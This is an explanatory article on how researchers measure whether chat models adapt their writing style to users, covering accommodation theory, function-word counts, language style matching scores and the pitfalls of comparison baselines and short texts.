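# Measuring how far chat models copy their users' writing style

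## What style accommodation is and what a measurement has to show

Style accommodation is a change in how one party to a conversation writes or speaks, caused by how the other party writes or speaks. Social psychologists have studied it in people since the early 1970s, at first in accents and in bilingual speakers' choice of language. Researchers now look for it in chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT, by comparing users' messages with the models' replies.

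Two users might ask a chat model the same question in different styles. One types "hey so i spilled red wine on my wool jumper lol how do i get it out", and the other types "Could you please advise me on removing a red wine stain from a woollen jumper?" The model might tell the casual user "Oh no! Don't rub it, just blot it and dab on some cold water with a bit of dish soap", and the formal one "Blot the stain without rubbing, then apply cold water containing a little mild detergent." The advice is the same, but the style shifts toward each user's, which is called convergence. If the model instead sent both users the second reply word for word, it would not be accommodating their styles. Answering the casual user more formally than the formal one would be divergence.

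A model that adapts to its users and a model that writes formally to everyone would both answer a formal request formally. To tell them apart, a measurement also needs the reply to the same request written casually. Recorded conversations usually lack this second exchange, because people rarely make the same request in two styles.

### Why people converge

The vocabulary for style accommodation comes from communication accommodation theory, which the social psychologist Howard Giles and his collaborators developed over several decades. Giles and Ogay (2007), in *Communication Accommodation Theory*, describe convergence as adapting one's behaviour to become more similar to the other person, and divergence as accentuating the differences. Maintenance is keeping one's own style whatever the other person does. Their example of convergence is John Dean, President Nixon's counsel, who adjusted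 the formality of his language to match that of four senators who questioned him at the 1973 Watergate hearings, presumably to sound convincing.

Giles, Coupland and Coupland (1991) retell the classic case of divergence, a Welsh experiment, in *Communication, context, and consequence*. Adults learning Welsh answered survey questions in a language laboratory from a very English-sounding speaker. He asked why they bothered with a "dying language with a dismal future". One woman was silent for a while, then quietly conjugated a rude verb into the microphone. The learners' Welsh accents were broader in their answers to this question than in their answers to an earlier neutral one.

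The theory explains such shifts by the speaker's motives. People tend to like those who resemble them, so a speaker who wants approval moves closer to the other person's style, which also makes the speaker easier to understand. A speaker who wants to stress membership of a different group moves away from that style. Some of the theory's predictions have held up. Giles and colleagues cite a study in which speakers with a stronger need for approval converged more on their partner's loudness and pauses, and another from Taiwan in which salespeople converged more toward customers than customers did toward them.

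Speakers' behaviour does not always match their motive, however, and counting words can at best measure the behaviour. In studies that Giles and colleagues describe, speakers shifted toward the way they *believed* their partner spoke, so two people of unequal status who had started out sounding alike ended up further apart, even though each was trying to converge. Giles and Ogay add a case from Spain, where Castilian speakers who tried out their Catalan often got an answer in Castilian. Answering in Castilian counts as convergence, but its purpose was to keep the Castilian speakers at a distance.

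Convergence also comes in degrees. If a person who talks at 50 words a minute has a partner who talks at 100, the person can speed up to 75, to 100, or past 100. People can also converge on one feature while diverging on another.

The psychologists Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod offered an explanation that doesn't require a motive. Their interactive alignment account, set out in *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue* (2004), relies on priming, in which meeting a word or sentence structure makes a person more likely to use it soon afterwards. *Why is conversation so easy?* (Garrod and Pickering, 2004) gives a shorter version. When Nicola says something to Harry, her words activate certain representations in his mind. Harry draws on the same representations when he speaks, and he tends to reuse them because they are already active.

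The best evidence comes from a game in which two people take turns describing pictures, and one of them secretly follows the experimenters' script. The other player tends to copy the structure of the scripted description in their next one. After "the cowboy offering the banana to the robber", for example, they are more likely to put the recipient last, following "to", than if the script had mentioned the robber before the banana. The effect is stronger when both descriptions use the same verb.

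In *Divergence in Dialogue*, Healey, Purver and Howes (2014) took about 100,000 turns from two collections of everyday British conversation and compared each turn with the five before it. As a baseline, they replaced the partner's turns with turns from elsewhere in the collection. After allowing for repeated words, they found that people reused their partner's sentence structures *less* than chance in the very next turn, where priming should be strongest. The shortfall was small, about 0.02 in one collection and 0.01 in the other on a scale from 0 to 1, but the priming account predicts more reuse than chance. Their explanation is that people take up each other's words in order to correct, contrast or object, and need new sentences to do it.

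The alignment account also leaves room for motives, since Garrod and Pickering allow that a speaker's goals can inhibit or promote alignment. A 2004 commentary, *Is alignment always the result of automatic priming?*, argued for processes that are less automatic than priming but not fully deliberate. In *Communication Accommodation Theory*, Giles and Gardikiotis (2025) group style matching and interactive alignment under accommodation for convenience and leave the mechanisms open. The same approach makes sense for chat models, because the user's wording is part of the input from which a model computes its reply, whether or not the model has anything like a social motive.

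### Counting function words

To measure style, researchers need features that the topic does not dictate. A reply about a wool jumper will contain the word "jumper" however the user writes, so most researchers use function words: pronouns, articles, prepositions, conjunctions, negations and other short grammatical words. English has fewer than 400 of these, yet they make up more than half of daily speech, as Chung and Pennebaker (2007) report in *The Psychological Functions of Function Words*. They imagine three people who like ice cream. One would "have to say" so, another finds the experience of eating a scoop "quite satisfactory", and the last says "Yummy. Good stuff." The three speakers differ considerably in their pronouns, articles and word length, even though they express nearly the same opinion. People also pay almost no attention to their function words, which makes deliberate imitation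 unlikely.

The standard tool for the counting is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a dictionary-based program. For the version that Chung and Pennebaker describe, judges sorted about 2,000 words and word stems into several dozen categories, some grammatical and some based on emotion or subject matter. The program looks up each word of a text and reports every category as a percentage of all the words, so a 50-word reply with four articles scores 8 per cent for articles. It doesn't take context into account, so it counts "mad" in "I'm mad about my lover" as anger. This is less of a problem for function words than for emotion words, since "the" is an article in any context.

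Function words still don't reflect style alone. Chung and Pennebaker concede that nobody has ruled out that a speaker's goals and situation drive the use of these words. For example, a request for personal advice contains many uses of "I" and "my" for reasons unrelated to style.

Function words are also only one feature of style, and a result for one feature does not carry over to others. *Exploring Linguistic Style Matching in Online Communities* (Ananthasubramaniam, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined 2.3 million two-person conversations on Reddit. Comments with more function words drew replies with more function words, and formal comments drew formal replies, after controlling for the length of both comments and community norms. Matching on function words was stronger in quick replies, and matching on formality was stronger in slow ones. The researchers interpreted the first as reflex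 and the second as strategy, which is plausible, though reply time is only an indirect sign of either. They also found no correlation between the two kinds of matching, but they computed it across random subsets of the data, which differ mainly by chance, so the result is weak evidence that the two are unrelated.

Weise and Levitan (2018) provide firmer evidence in *Looking for structure in lexical and acoustic-prosodic entrainment behaviors*. They applied 18 measures of adaptation, covering pitch, loudness, speaking rate and choice of words, to more than 2,000 recorded conversations. They had expected adapting on one feature to be linked to adapting on another, but found virtually no link.

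### Base models and instruction-tuned models

To make a chat model, developers first train a base model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Given half a conversation, a base model writes a likely continuation. Because most documents keep to one style, that continuation tends to resemble the text before it. The developers then train the model further on sample requests with good answers, and often on people's ratings of its replies. This produces an instruction-tuned model, which follows requests and behaves as an assistant.

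This further training could reduce or increase accommodation. It usually gives the model a recognisable style of its own, polite and orderly, which would make replies more uniform. But raters may prefer replies that sound like themselves, in which case the training would reward convergence.

### Three findings under one name

Researchers have used "convergence" for the likeness of two texts, for a reply that shifts when the turn before it shifts, and for likeness that grows as a conversation goes on. Levitan and Hirschberg (2011), in *Measuring acoustic-prosodic entrainment with respect to multiple levels and dimensions*, call these proximity, synchrony and convergence, keeping the last word for growth alone. Each can occur without the others. Suppose that someone counts pronouns per 100 words over four exchanges in each of three invented conversations:

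| Conversation | User's turns | Model's replies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alike throughout | 10, 12, 10, 12 | 11, 11, 11, 11 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Shifting together | 6, 10, 6, 10 | 16, 20, 16, 20 | 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| Drawing closer | 8, 9, 9, 8 | 20, 18, 16, 14 | 12, 9, 7, 6 |

In the conversation marked "alike throughout", the model's rate never changes and just happens to match the user's. In the one where the two rates shift together, the model's rate rises and falls by exactly as much as the user's, but the texts are never alike and get no closer. In the one marked "drawing closer", the gap halves, but the model's rate falls by two at every reply, whether the user's rate has risen, fallen or stayed the same. Replies that become terser as a conversation goes on would produce the same numbers.

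Levitan and Hirschberg found such splits in real speech. They analysed twelve sessions in which pairs of people, separated by a curtain, played computer games together. Partners' average pitch drew closer between the first half of a session and the second, but even in the second half partners were not reliably more alike than people who had never been paired. Where one speaker took over from the other, every feature was positively correlated between the two, from 0.15 for speaking rate to 0.50 for peak loudness. The most persuasive comparison used the speakers who took part in two sessions with different partners, as most did. In loudness they were closer to their current partner than to themselves in the other session, but in average pitch they were closer to themselves.

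The measures overlap. Weise and Levitan found correlations of 0.64 to 0.95 between likeness at turn changes and shifting together. They attributed this to how the measures are defined, because two speakers who stay close at every exchange must move up and down together. The "alike throughout" conversation is an exception only because the user's rate barely changes.

Whether a model appears to adapt to its users can depend on the measure used. Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026), in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, studied 1,319 conversations between users and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model's use of function words strongly matched the user's from its first reply, and the match then levelled off, while users gradually moved closer to the model. A test that looked only for growing similarity would have detected adaptation only by the users.

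Of the three, the shifting reply comes closest to accommodation, in which the user's style causes the model's style to change. But something else may cause the shift. A user who chats for a while and then asks for help with a job application will probably write more formally from then on, and so will the model, because job applications are formal.

### Alike without adapting

Two texts can be alike even when neither writer has adapted to the other. Genre can have a large effect. In the archive of texts that Chung and Pennebaker analysed, "I" makes up about 1 per cent of the words in published writing and more than 5 per cent in diaries and personal stories, so two diarists who have never met will match each other on that word better than either matches a newspaper. Topic also makes texts similar. If a user describes a quarrel with a sister and a model comments on it, both will write "she"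 often. Habit is a particular problem with chat models, because a model with one fixed style will score as similar to every user who happens to share that style. A sample full of such users will show high similarity even if the model never adapts.

The random pairings of Healey and colleagues give an idea of how similar two unrelated lines can be. In one real exchange, a speaker remarks "it looks a good vehicle yeah" and the partner answers "it does very handy". On a scale from 0 to 1, the answer scores 0.14 for shared words and 0.12 for shared structure. When they replaced the answer with a line from an unrelated conversation, about something that had been "so good grilled", the scores were higher, at 0.20 for words and 0.33 for structure.

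## Choosing the conversations and the comparison text

Unrelated lines can score as similar, so a similarity score means little without another score to compare it with. Anyone measuring a model's accommodation therefore has to decide where to get the conversations and what to compare the replies with, and both decisions can change the result.

### Where the conversations come from

In turn replacement, a model takes over one side of an existing human dialogue. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, did this with sixteen models and three collections of English dialogues. The model read the first five turns, then wrote the sixth, eighth, tenth and so on in place of the original participant. At the sixth turn, the model and the person were responding to the same conversation, so neither topic nor situation can explain a difference between them.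 The design shows whether a model matches the previous turn more closely than a person did in the same position.

Later turns are less comparable. The partner's seventh turn still answers the human's sixth turn, so the model has to continue a conversation in which nobody reacts to what it wrote. The model can also imitate the person it replaces, who wrote two of the first five turns, whereas a chatbot talking to a user has no such turns to copy. Blevins and colleagues found that, on most measures, the model's first reply resembled the replaced person's earlier turns more than the partner's.

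Logs of real chatbot use avoid this artificiality. Chen and colleagues took their GPT-4o conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) sampled up to 5,000 WildChat conversations in each of eight languages. Logs can show how similar the user's and model's writing is in ordinary use, but almost nothing in them is controlled. The user picks the topic and decides when to stop, each side reacts to the other, and a hidden system prompt (standing instructions to the model) may have influenced the model's tone.

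Chat logs also contain no human reply to the message the model answered, so Blevins took human scores from other collections, including technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. An English WildChat conversation in the sample has about 2,560 tokens (words or pieces of words) and an Ubuntu one about 240, although the average number of turns is the same. A writer has many more chances to use any given kind of word in a message ten times as long, so the human scores are only a rough guide.

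When two models talk to each other, the researcher can fix the topic and set each side's starting style. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, gave 17 copies of GPT-4o different styles, such as "hesitant and unsure" or "bold and unapologetic". Each pair of copies discussed what makes a day good, which made 136 conversations. The grammatical structures a copy used in the second half of a conversation appeared more often in what its partner had said in the first half than in the first half of an unrelated conversation.

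This shows that models can become more alike with no human involved, but not how a model behaves with a user. The result also depends on which conversations are included. Kandra and colleagues dropped 12 of the 136 because they ended in repeating patterns. That was sensible, since two models repeating the same lines to each other would score as almost perfect convergence, but a study that kept them would probably have reported more adaptation.

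The remaining design is to write one request in several styles, as in the wool-jumper example, and test directly whether a change in the user's style changes the model's. For *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) took 427 WildChat requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and had GPT-4 write each request in two versions. One version contained hedges, tag questions, "we" and adjectives such as "lovely", which earlier research associates with women's writing, and the other avoided them.

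It is hard to change a prompt's style without also changing the request. Human raters judged that 57 of 60 rewritten prompts preserved the original task. Even so, in one published pair the plain version is an instruction to compose an email, while the other begins "Let's compose an email together". The reply to the second offers to help and suggests starting with a basic structure, which is a sensible answer to an invitation to collaborate and not necessarily an imitation of style. The measured success rate also depends heavily on how strictly "the same request" is defined. In *PersonaFactory* (2026), which restyled users' messages automatically, the core request survived in about 96 per cent of messages, but only 61.5 to 78 per cent still made the same request under a strict test.

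### What to compare the reply with

Each comparison removes some explanations for a high score and leaves others:

| Comparison | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The human's own turn | Topic and situation | The model's fixed habits |
| A random human turn from the collection | Likeness common to the whole collection | Topic, and the model's fixed habits |
| A partner from another conversation | The model's fixed habits | Topic and task |
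| A partner from another conversation on the same topic | Fixed habits and part of the topic | What each user wanted to know about it |
| The same conversation with its turns shuffled | Topic and both writers' habits | Whether the model adapted once and then stayed put |

The human's own reply can be an easy standard for a model to beat. One of the collections that Blevins and colleagues used consists of interviews from the American radio network NPR, where a short question often gets a long answer. On a scale from 0 to 1 for matching the length of the previous turn, the real replies scored 0.459 and random turns scored 0.460. A model that answered every question with something equally short would score higher than the human guests, even though its answers would make a dull interview.

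A random turn is easy to outscore for a different reason. It doesn't respond to the previous turn. In the same interviews, people's real replies scored 0.26 for repeating names from the previous turn, against 0.01 for random turns. Most of that difference surely comes from two people discussing the same person or place. The random turns were also written by humans, so a model can outscore them through some constant feature of its own style, without having adapted to anyone.

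The comparison has to involve the same model to remove the effect of the model's habits. Chen and colleagues compared each GPT-4o reply with the user message before it, and then with a random message from another conversation. The model's habits are the same in both cases and cancel out, but the effect of topic remains. If a user asks about a Python error, the question and the answer will both read like writing about code, whereas the random message may ask for a poem. When they ran the comparison from the users' side, they found a gap of 0.055 in coding conversations and 0.018 in those that fitted none of their topic labels, and they attributed the larger gap to topic. Drawing the random message from another coding conversation would help, but messages on the same topic can still differ in style, as a beginner's plea for help with Python differs from a terse bug report.

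Chance also affects the result, because each message has only one random partner. Chen and colleagues ran the users' side of their analysis through two separately written programs, which drew different partners. Similarity grew by 0.002 per turn in one and 0.004 in the other, and only the latter was statistically significant. Ten further sets of random partners gave values between 0.0028 and 0.0047, all significant, which is much more reassuring than either result alone.

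Comparing speakers with people from other conversations can give conflicting results, even for humans. In Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls between Americans who didn't know each other, Chen and colleagues found that speakers resembled their partner's previous turn less than a random turn from another call, in both function words and sentence structure. Kandra and colleagues compared the first and second halves of Switchboard calls and found more shared structure within a call than between calls. Both findings can be true because people often respond to a long story with just "uh-huh", which resembles the story very little, but may still come to share constructions over ten minutes.

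Shuffling the turns of a conversation keeps the topic and the writers the same and changes only the order. Healey and colleagues used it to test whether people repeat their own sentence structures from turn to turn. After allowing for repeated words, they found no more repetition in the real order than in a random one. Shuffling a chat model's replies within a conversation would test whether the model adapts its style to each user message. But a model that picked up a casual tone in its first reply and kept it would score the same in any order. Since GPT-4o's match with its users was strong from the first reply and then levelled off, a shuffled comparison could miss most of that match.

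### The same reply under two comparisons

Blevins and colleagues quote an exchange, apparently from a flower shop, in which a customer says "I will take ten." The human replied, "Do you want to add some baby's breath for that?" The largest base model in the study, from Meta's Llama 3 family, wrote, "Do you want them delivered?"

The score for matching length is 1 minus the ratio of the difference between the two word counts to their sum. The customer used 4 words and the human reply has 10, so the human reply scores 1 − 6/14, or 0.57. The model's 5-word reply scores 1 − 1/9, or 0.89, so the model over-converges compared with the human reply.

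Now suppose the model wrote "Would you like a bag?" to a customer in another shop. That reply also has 5 words, so it too scores 0.89 against "I will take ten." The within-versus-between gap is therefore zero. The flower-shop reply is closer to the customer's length than the human reply was, but no closer than a reply meant for somebody else. A model that always writes five words would produce both results.

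Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*. Pairs of GPT-5 agents played a game in which one describes an abstract shape and the other has to find it. The researchers measured the share of turns containing a description that both partners used. It was 0.979 for GPT-5 and about one in five for humans, so by the human standard GPT-5 converges very strongly. They then combined turns from two different pairs who were describing the same shape at a similar stage of the game. With these false partners, GPT-5 scored 0.982, slightly higher than with the real ones, while shared descriptions almost disappeared among humans.

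Wang and colleagues attribute GPT-5's score to shared vocabulary and length. Its turns averaged about 59 tokens, compared with 7 for humans, and a long enough description of a shape will overlap with almost any other. However, a score of 0.98 leaves hardly any room for a real partner to score higher, so the test could easily have missed some adaptation. Real pairs did have a modest advantage when the measure was how much material the partners shared, rather than whether they shared any.

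### Settings that move the score

Researchers also set reply length themselves, often for practical reasons. Blevins and colleagues cut replies off at 40 tokens. This matters little for everyday dialogues, with turns of about 13 words, but turns in the radio interviews average 48 words, so the models couldn't write a reply of ordinary length. The published length scores can't be used to measure the limit's effect, because all sixteen models have the same scores for the interviews as for film dialogues, to five decimal places. This is presumably a copying error.

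The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?*, Mayor, Bietti and Bangerter (2025) had models simulate Switchboard calls, matching each to a real call by topic and by the speakers' age, gender and education. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 scored 0.08 for repeating words from the previous turn early in the call and 0.10 later on. When they added instructions about greetings, goodbyes and words such as "okay" and "oh", it scored 0.04 throughout. The human calls scored 0.03, so GPT-4 repeated its partner's words about three times as much as people did with the basic prompt, but only slightly more with the longer one. The longer prompt slightly increased similarity in sentence structure. Similar instructions led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to begin 77 per cent of its turns with "oh", and two speakers who both do that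 will match on the word even if neither has adapted to the other.

The speaker labels in the prompt may also affect the results. Blevins and colleagues labeled the two speakers "user" and "assistant" and told the model to continue the conversation. In their sample prompt, the user is a hotel employee and the assistant is a guest ordering breakfast. An instruction-tuned model has been trained to be helpful as the assistant, so it may write an unnatural guest. A base model hasn't had this training, so the labels could explain part of any difference between the two kinds of model.

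Temperature controls how often a model picks something other than its most likely next word. Blevins and colleagues used a fairly low value, 0.4, and excluded the least likely words. Low settings make replies more predictable, and they may increase copying in a model that tends to repeat its context. The researchers chose their settings in a small trial on film dialogues and then ran each model once per collection, so the results don't show how much the scores depend on the settings.

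Text that the user didn't write is a common source of error in logs. In the conversations that Chen and colleagues analysed, user messages have a mean length of 324 tokens but a median of 18, because a few users pasted in very long texts. If someone pastes a rental contract and asks for a summary, the contract's prepositions count as the user's style, and a summary that resembles the contract counts as accommodation. Removing pasted passages before scoring would prevent this, although they aren't always easy to recognise.

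Turn replacement has a similar problem, because many popular dialogue collections are not spontaneous conversation. Of the three that Blevins and colleagues used, one holds everyday dialogues written by learners of English, one holds film scripts, and the third is the radio interviews. A screenwriter invents both sides of a conversation, so neither character is really responding to the other. In the film scripts, the original replies matched the previous turn better than random turns did on only one of nine classes of function words, compared with eight in the interviews. Film characters may therefore converge much less than real people would, and a model could outscore them without converging as much as a real person.

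## Scoring function-word similarity with language style matching

Psychologists usually score the likeness of two people's function words with language style matching (LSM), a number from 0 to 1. The calculation starts from the percentages that LIWC reports for nine categories, such as articles and negations. For one category, the formula is

LSM = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b + 0.0001)

where *a* and *b* are the percentages of the two texts' words that fall into the category. If personal pronouns make up 6.4 per cent of one person's words and 5.7 per cent of the other's, the difference is 0.7, the sum is 12.1 and the score is 0.94. Because the formula divides by the sum, a gap of two percentage points matters more in a rare category than in a common one: 1 and 3 per cent score 0.50, while 11 and 13 per cent score 0.92. The 0.0001 prevents division by zero when neither text has any words in the category,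 as the program makers' guide explains (LIWC's *Understanding and Using LSM*). The overall score is the average of the nine category scores.

Suppose a user tells a chat model, "I left my bike in the rain and it rusted." The model replies, "You can scrub the rust with steel wool and some vinegar. Dry the chain and put fresh oil on it." Sorting the words by hand gives these scores:

| Category | User (10 words) | Reply (20 words) | Score |
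|---|---|---|---|
| Personal pronouns | 20% | 5% | 0.40 |
| Impersonal pronouns | 10% | 5% | 0.67 |
| Articles | 10% | 10% | 1.00 |
| Conjunctions | 10% | 10% | 1.00 |
| Prepositions | 10% | 10% | 1.00 |
| Auxiliary verbs | 0% | 5% | 0.00 |
| Common adverbs | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Negations | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Quantifiers | 0% | 5% | 0.00 |

The average is 0.67.

### What LSM predicts in people

*Language Style Matching as a Predictor of Social Dynamics in Small Groups* (Gonzales, Hancock and Pennebaker, 2010) tested the then-new measure on 324 students, who worked in same-sex groups of four to six, some face to face and some by online chat. (The paper reports 70 groups in its abstract but 75 in its method section.) Each group spent ten minutes getting acquainted and 25 minutes looking up quiz answers in almanacs. The researchers compared each member's words with the pooled words of the rest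 of the group, and afterwards asked the members how much they had liked one another.

Members of groups with higher LSM liked one another more. After controlling for the group's size, sex and means of communication, an LSM score one standard deviation higher was associated with liking 0.28 standard deviations higher. This link is modest, and the number of words a group produced predicted liking much better, at 0.70. Higher LSM was also associated with better quiz results, but only in groups that met face to face. In the online groups, which are the closer comparison for a chatbot, the estimate was slightly negative and could easily have been due to chance.

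The groups' LSM scores also differed very little, with an average of 0.88 and a standard deviation of 0.03, so a score of 0.85 was fairly low for students who had just met. Of the nine categories, negations had the lowest average, at 0.79, and personal pronouns the highest, at 0.92.

A later study applied LSM to dating. *Little words*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes the main results. In 40 speed dates, the odds that both people wanted to meet again roughly tripled with each standard deviation increase in LSM. Both wanted to meet again after 33.3 per cent of the dates with above-median LSM and after 9.1 per cent of the others. With 40 dates, those percentages must be 6 of 18 and 2 of 22, so the speed-dating result depends on eight successful dates. The same researchers also scored the instant messages of 86 couples. Three months later, 76.7 per cent of the couples with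 above-median LSM were still together, compared with 53.5 per cent of the rest.

Neither study can show whether matching causes people to like each other or results from it, because the researchers only observed how people wrote and spoke. A Language Log post made this point in criticizing a magazine article that had presented the dating study as advice on how to make someone fall in love. The post also noted that links between function words and social outcomes are robust by the standards of social psychology but rather weak in absolute terms.

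In *Associations between language style matching and relationship commitment and satisfaction*, Bierstetel, Farrell and colleagues (2020), including one of the researchers from the dating study, later studied why couples with high LSM stay together. They expected such couples to be more committed, but found this only in the first of five samples, which had 82 people. Across all 383 couples, LSM had a correlation of 0.05 with commitment and 0.10 with satisfaction, and neither was clearly different from zero. They did not test again whether couples stayed together, so the earlier finding may still be right, but the results do not support the most obvious explanation for it. Despite these results, *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025), a paper on companion chatbots, still calls higher LSM "a robust correlate of positive social outcomes".

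Even the favourable results come from fairly long texts. The speed daters spoke about 429 words each, and the members of the couples each wrote around 1,000 words in each of three periods. None of these studies tested whether LSM is meaningful for a single message of ten or twenty words.

### Likeness without a direction

The formula gives the same score whichever text comes first. If the user had written the advice about vinegar and the model had written the line about the rain, the score would still be 0.67. A high score could mean that the model adapted to the user, that the user adapted to the model, or that the two wrote alike from the start. To separate the user's adaptation from the model's in ChatGPT conversations, Blevins instead used a coordination score, which measures each direction separately.

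The dissertation *Three explanations for the link between language style matching and liking* compared three reasons why two people may use function words similarly. Their styles may converge during the conversation, they may have similar backgrounds and personalities, or one of them may have a typical style, which resembles most other people's. In four-minute meetings, men and women were more interested in contacting partners whose style had converged with theirs, but men were also more interested in women whose usual style already resembled their own. In eight-minute online chats, matching predicted only the men's interest. For chat models, typicality is more of a problem than similar backgrounds or personalities, because a model's fixed style may already resemble that of many users.

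The roles that two people take can also affect the score. Language Log suggested that LSM may partly reflect how balanced a conversation is, since two people who take turns telling stories will use similar kinds of words. Most chatbot conversations are less balanced, because one side asks and the other explains. The nine categories are coarse enough to hide some of the resulting difference in word use. In the bike example, the user writes "I" and "my" because the bicycle is theirs, and the model writes "you" because it is giving advice. All three words count as personal pronouns, so they add to the match.

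*GEMCo* (2026) uses LSM to compare real counselling chats in German, which are confidential, with drafted and role-played substitutes. It gives each whole conversation one score, which avoids the problem with short texts. The median was 0.794 for the real chats and 0.768 for the substitutes, and *GEMCo* concludes that counsellor and client attune to each other more in the real chats. That may well be true, but the real counsellors and clients could also have scored higher because they already wrote more alike.

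### Words that neither text contains

Short texts create a further problem because they lack many of the nine categories. When neither text contains a category, the formula gives 1 − 0/0.0001, a perfect score of 1. When only one text contains it, the score is almost 0, however rarely that text uses it.

In the bike example, adverbs and negations score 1 because neither message contains any. The single words "can" and "some" lower the scores for auxiliary verbs and quantifiers to 0. Adding one "not" to the reply would lower the overall score from 0.67 to about 0.55. If the model had answered only "Sorry", it would have scored 0.44, because four categories would be absent from both messages.

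Two unrelated turns can score high on a word category because neither uses it. Suppose each turn has a 10 per cent chance of containing a negation, regardless of what the other speaker writes. Both turns will lack a negation 81 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and score 1. Exactly one will contain a negation 18 per cent of the time, and the score will be about 0. In the remaining 1 per cent, both contain one, and the score depends on how often each uses them. The average score is therefore between 0.81 and 0.82. If 30 per cent of turns contained a negation, it would be between 0.49 and 0.58.

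If a model that never writes a negation takes the place of one speaker, it matches whenever the partner's turn also has none, so it scores 0.90. That is higher than the score of about 0.81 for two unrelated people, even though the model's use of negations doesn't depend on what its partner writes.

Real scores look much like this. Blevins and colleagues applied LSM turn by turn in their turn-replacement study. In DailyDialog, a collection of everyday dialogues written by learners of English, random turns scored 0.810 for negation and the real human replies scored 0.824. The high score for real replies is therefore little evidence that people match each other's negations, since random turns score almost as high. When Blevins later computed a coordination score for human speakers in the same collection, the score for negation was −0.005, which is indistinguishable from zero.

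The same thing happens with a model's use of quantifiers, such as "some" and "many". Only 27 per cent of the human turns contain one. In DailyDialog, the largest Llama base model scored 0.69 for quantifiers, well above the human score of 0.59. Blevins and colleagues checked whether the model was responding to its partner. They found that it used fewer quantifiers than the human it replaced at similar rates in both conditions, 28.6 per cent of cases when the partner had just used one and 24.1 per cent when the partner had not. They concluded that at least part of the model's apparent over-convergence came from using uncommon words less. In the flower-shop exchange, the customer's "I will take ten" has no quantifier. The model's reply, "Do you want them delivered?", also has none and scores 1, while the human florist's reply offers "some baby's breath" and scores 0.

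A model that habitually overuses function words gets a lower score. In nearly half of its turns, the largest instruction-tuned model from Google's Gemma family used more conjunctions than the human it replaced. Its conjunction score was 0.41, compared with 0.50 for the humans. So a difference in LSM between a base model and an instruction-tuned one may come from how often each uses certain words, regardless of what the user writes.

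Whether models score higher or lower than humans can depend on the kind of dialogue. In the radio interviews, human replies scored 0.62 for negation, and all eight Llama models scored higher, between 0.77 and 0.82. In the film scripts, human replies scored 0.74, and the same eight models scored lower, between 0.54 and 0.70. This reversal is more likely to come from differences in the share of turns containing a negation, both between the collections and between humans and models, than from the models over-converging with radio hosts and under-converging with film characters. In the interviews, the 40-token limit also left the models less room than the human guests had to say "not" or "never".

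### Comparing each turn with the one before

Pooling all of a speaker's words avoids most of these empty categories but discards the order of the conversation. If function words made up 33 per cent of each speaker's words on average, pooled LSM would be a perfect 1, even if one speaker used many whenever the other used few.

German researchers designed reciprocal LSM (rLSM) to deal with this. It applies the LSM formula to each turn and the turn it answers, then averages the scores for each speaker separately. In an invented conversation where both speakers averaged 33 per cent but varied from turn to turn, LSM was 1 and rLSM was 0.51.

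The researchers also scored a 39-word excerpt from *Romeo and Juliet*. Function words make up 60 per cent of Romeo's first line and 25 per cent of Benvolio's answer, so Benvolio scores 1 − 35/85, or 0.59, for that line. Over the whole excerpt, Romeo scores 0.77 and Benvolio 0.71. The researchers took this to mean that Romeo matches more, but the difference means very little because the excerpt is so short and Shakespeare wrote both parts.

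For chat models, the more important change is how rLSM handles absent categories:

| Preceding turn | Reply | LSM | rLSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks the category | Lacks it | 1 | Left out |
| Lacks the category | Contains it | About 0 | Left out |
| Contains the category | Lacks it | About 0 | About 0 |
| Contains the category | Contains it | From the formula | From the formula |

The reasoning is that nobody can copy a word their partner didn't use. In the bike example, only the five categories in the user's message count, and the reply scores 0.81. "Sorry" falls from 0.44 to a more sensible 0. The model that never writes a negation also scores 0 for negations, because only its replies to messages containing a negation count.

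The researchers tried both measures on recorded conversations between 77 pairs of German students who hadn't met before. The median was 0.82 with LSM and 0.17 with rLSM, and the two scores were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.09. The researchers argued that the lower figure is the more accurate estimate of coordination. But turns averaged fewer than 12 words, so a reply would often lack a category that the previous turn contained, and would score 0 for it. The low median may therefore reflect short turns as much as weak coordination.

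A model's habits can still raise rLSM. If a model puts a "not" in every reply, it will never get a zero for negation, even though it writes the same way to everyone. This is because rLSM leaves out cases where the user's message has no negation, and in the remaining cases the reply always has one too. Long replies have a similar advantage, because several hundred words will contain nearly every category by chance. Each speaker's score also still measures likeness without adjusting for how that speaker usually writes. Taking the within-versus-between gap in rLSM would remove much of the effect of habit, but the score does not include this step.

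### Text length and absent categories

LIWC's *How It Works* advises some scepticism about texts with fewer than 25 to 50 words and says that 10,000 words give far more reliable results than 100. In a 25-word message, each word makes up four percentage points, so two people with identical habits score 0.67 for articles if one happens to use one article and the other uses two. In 500-word texts, the same one-article difference, 20 against 21, gives a score of 0.98.

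Many messages to chatbots are shorter than that minimum. In the GPT-4o conversations that Chen and colleagues studied, half of the user messages had 18 tokens or fewer. Researchers should therefore pool each speaker's turns before scoring LSM, which LIWC does by default when it reads a spreadsheet of turns. To follow change over time, they can pool the first and second halves of a long conversation separately, if both speakers wrote enough in each half.

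Both the message and the reply need enough words. The message about the bike contains five of the nine categories. If the model answered with 300 words that included all nine, four categories would score about 0 and the overall score could not exceed 5/9, or 0.56, however closely the model matched the user's style. A terse reply is more likely to score high simply because it can lack the same categories as the message.

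Categories that neither text contains should be left out of the average. In the bike example, this lowers the score from 0.67 to 0.58. Different replies may then be averaged over different categories, so the published results should include the number of categories behind each average. The same rule has to apply to the models, the human replies and the random turns, because changing the rule can move a score by more than the differences between them.

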